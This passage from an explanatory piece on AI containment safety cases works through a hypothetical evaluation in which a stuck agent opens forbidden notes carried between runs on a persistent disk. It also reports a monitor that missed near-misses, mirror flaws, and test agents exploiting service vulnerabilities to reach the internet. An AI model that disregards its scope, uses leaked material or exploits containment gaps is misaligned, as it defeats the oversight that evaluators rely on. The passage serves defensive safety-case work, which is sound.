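Two earlier steps had missed the disk because both ended long before the backup program started. The scripts that searched for leftover markers after each rebuild finished within an hour. The 300 runs lasted only an hour each, so their clean record was no evidence about the backup program.

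The evaluators search all 300 records and find two more agents that listed the old folders without opening them. They log both as near-misses. The monitor detected neither because the codes were inside the files, not in the folder names.

To test the explanation, the evaluators replay the run 40 times from just before the agent opened the notes. The agent opens them in 26 replays. This rate is far higher than 1 in 300 because every replay starts with the agent stuck and already looking at the folder. When a reminder of the scope is the last thing the agent has read, it opens the notes in 4 replays. With the disk disconnected, no replay reaches material from another run. The disk made the outcome possible, but the agent's disregard for the rule also contributed, and the reminder only partly corrects that.

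### The repair and the repeated step

Raftari argues that evaluators should restart only when they have evidence that they fixed the causal path, not just the last exploit they saw. Disconnecting the disk would not meet that standard, so the evaluators trace the fault to a setting in the recipe that kept anything labelled "permanent". They search for other items with that label and find a licence server that all the copies shared.

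They delete the setting, give every copy its own disk and licence server, and put the codes in folder names as well as files. The scripted checks now last nine hours, so that every scheduled program has run before the scripts search for markers. Lu says a restart requires a review of any persistent state that the evaluators will reuse. They now reuse only the recipe and the stored logs, which no agent can reach. Finally, two human testers spend three days trying, without success, to pass information between copies.

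The evaluators repeat the scripted checks and then the eight-hour step. They skip the one-hour step because every eight-hour run includes a first hour. This time, 300 runs produce no forbidden outcome.

They had set a limit of two attempts in advance. A model that produces the forbidden outcome in 1 per cent of runs would have about a 10 per cent chance of passing within two attempts. A sceptical reviewer might insist on counting the runs from both attempts instead of starting afresh. One forbidden outcome in 600 runs gives an upper bound of 0.8 per cent, which is still within the permitted rate. However, the first 300 runs were connected through the old disk, so they are weaker evidence than 300 independent runs.

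The failure also changes the written case:

| Part of the case | Before the failure | After the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | The evaluators rebuild every machine for each run. | Nothing that an agent can read or write survives a rebuild. |
| Agent's behaviour | No evidence about material from other runs | Defeater: a stuck agent often uses such material when it finds it. |
| Evidence from one-hour runs | Covers the whole environment | Covers only what happens in the first hour. |
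| Doubt about the environment | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Chance of affecting an outsider | 0.5% | 0.7% |

The evaluators raise the figure from 0.5 per cent because their checks missed a fault that was present in every run, and may have missed others. They could have left it unchanged by arguing that the repair makes the environment safer than they first believed. The people who approved the lower figure have to decide again, and they accept the new one.

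The ten-agent step passes on the first attempt. Before the last step, the testers find a flaw that would have let an agent write to the mirror. The evaluators fix it, repeat the scripted checks and complete 300 runs without a forbidden outcome.

### The two weakest links

After the July break-in, OpenAI cut most of the connections through which its models might reach the internet, but kept some for metrics, logging and authentication. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the company's test agents found vulnerabilities in almost all of these services, which gave them limited internet access. The hypothetical mirror has no outside connection during a run, so a similar flaw would give the agents control of the mirror without letting them reach the internet. However, the evaluators had to connect it to the internet to fill it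 with third-party software. If somebody fails to disconnect it before the run, that mistake defeats both the subclaim that the environment is described correctly and the subclaim that the boundary has no gaps.

Detection is the other weak point, because the evaluators found no violations in the 300 runs but may have missed some. Their last audit found 19 of 20 planted violations, so they can claim with 95 per cent confidence that it catches at least 78 per cent of similar ones. If it catches only 78 per cent, the upper bound on the chance of a forbidden outcome rises from 1 to about 1.3 per cent per run, and from 10 to about 12 per cent over ten runs. Real violations may also differ from the planted ones, as the two near-misses did.

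The evaluators also have to specify what their statement doesn't cover. Goemans and colleagues include "out-of-scope claims" in their template to show which parts of a full safety case they leave to others. OpenAI says that AI safety cases are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation because complexity emerges at each new level of capability. For that reason, the evaluators limit their statement to one version of the model.

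### The final statement

> **Safety statement for ten scored runs (invented example)**
>
> Across the ten runs, the model has at most a 10 per cent chance of causing a forbidden outcome, based on tests, and at most a 0.7 per cent chance of affecting anyone outside our sealed network, based on our judgement. Each run uses ten agents for eight hours, with 50 million tokens per agent, on a copy of a 20-machine network whose only outside connection is a frozen package mirror. Permission for the runs expires after 14 days, or immediately if any of these conditions changes. In the same setting, we detected no forbidden outcome in 300 practice runs. An earlier eight-hour test with one agent failed because a disk carried notes between runs. We removed the cause and repeated the test successfully, but we assume that the agents will use such material if they find it again. The weakest parts of this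 case are the package mirror and detection. An unknown flaw could give the agents control of the mirror, and they could then reach outsiders if we have also left it connected to the internet. Our audit missed one of 20 planted violations, and if it misses as many real ones as that result allows, the 10 per cent figure should be about 12 per cent. We do not claim that the agents will respect their limits, that the model is safe to release, or that a low score would show it to be harmless with internet access. We also make no claim about another version of the model, longer runs, larger groups or a live mirror. The programme owner, environment owner, security lead and incident lead have signed this statement. Any of them can refuse permission, and the security lead can stop every run without consulting the others.
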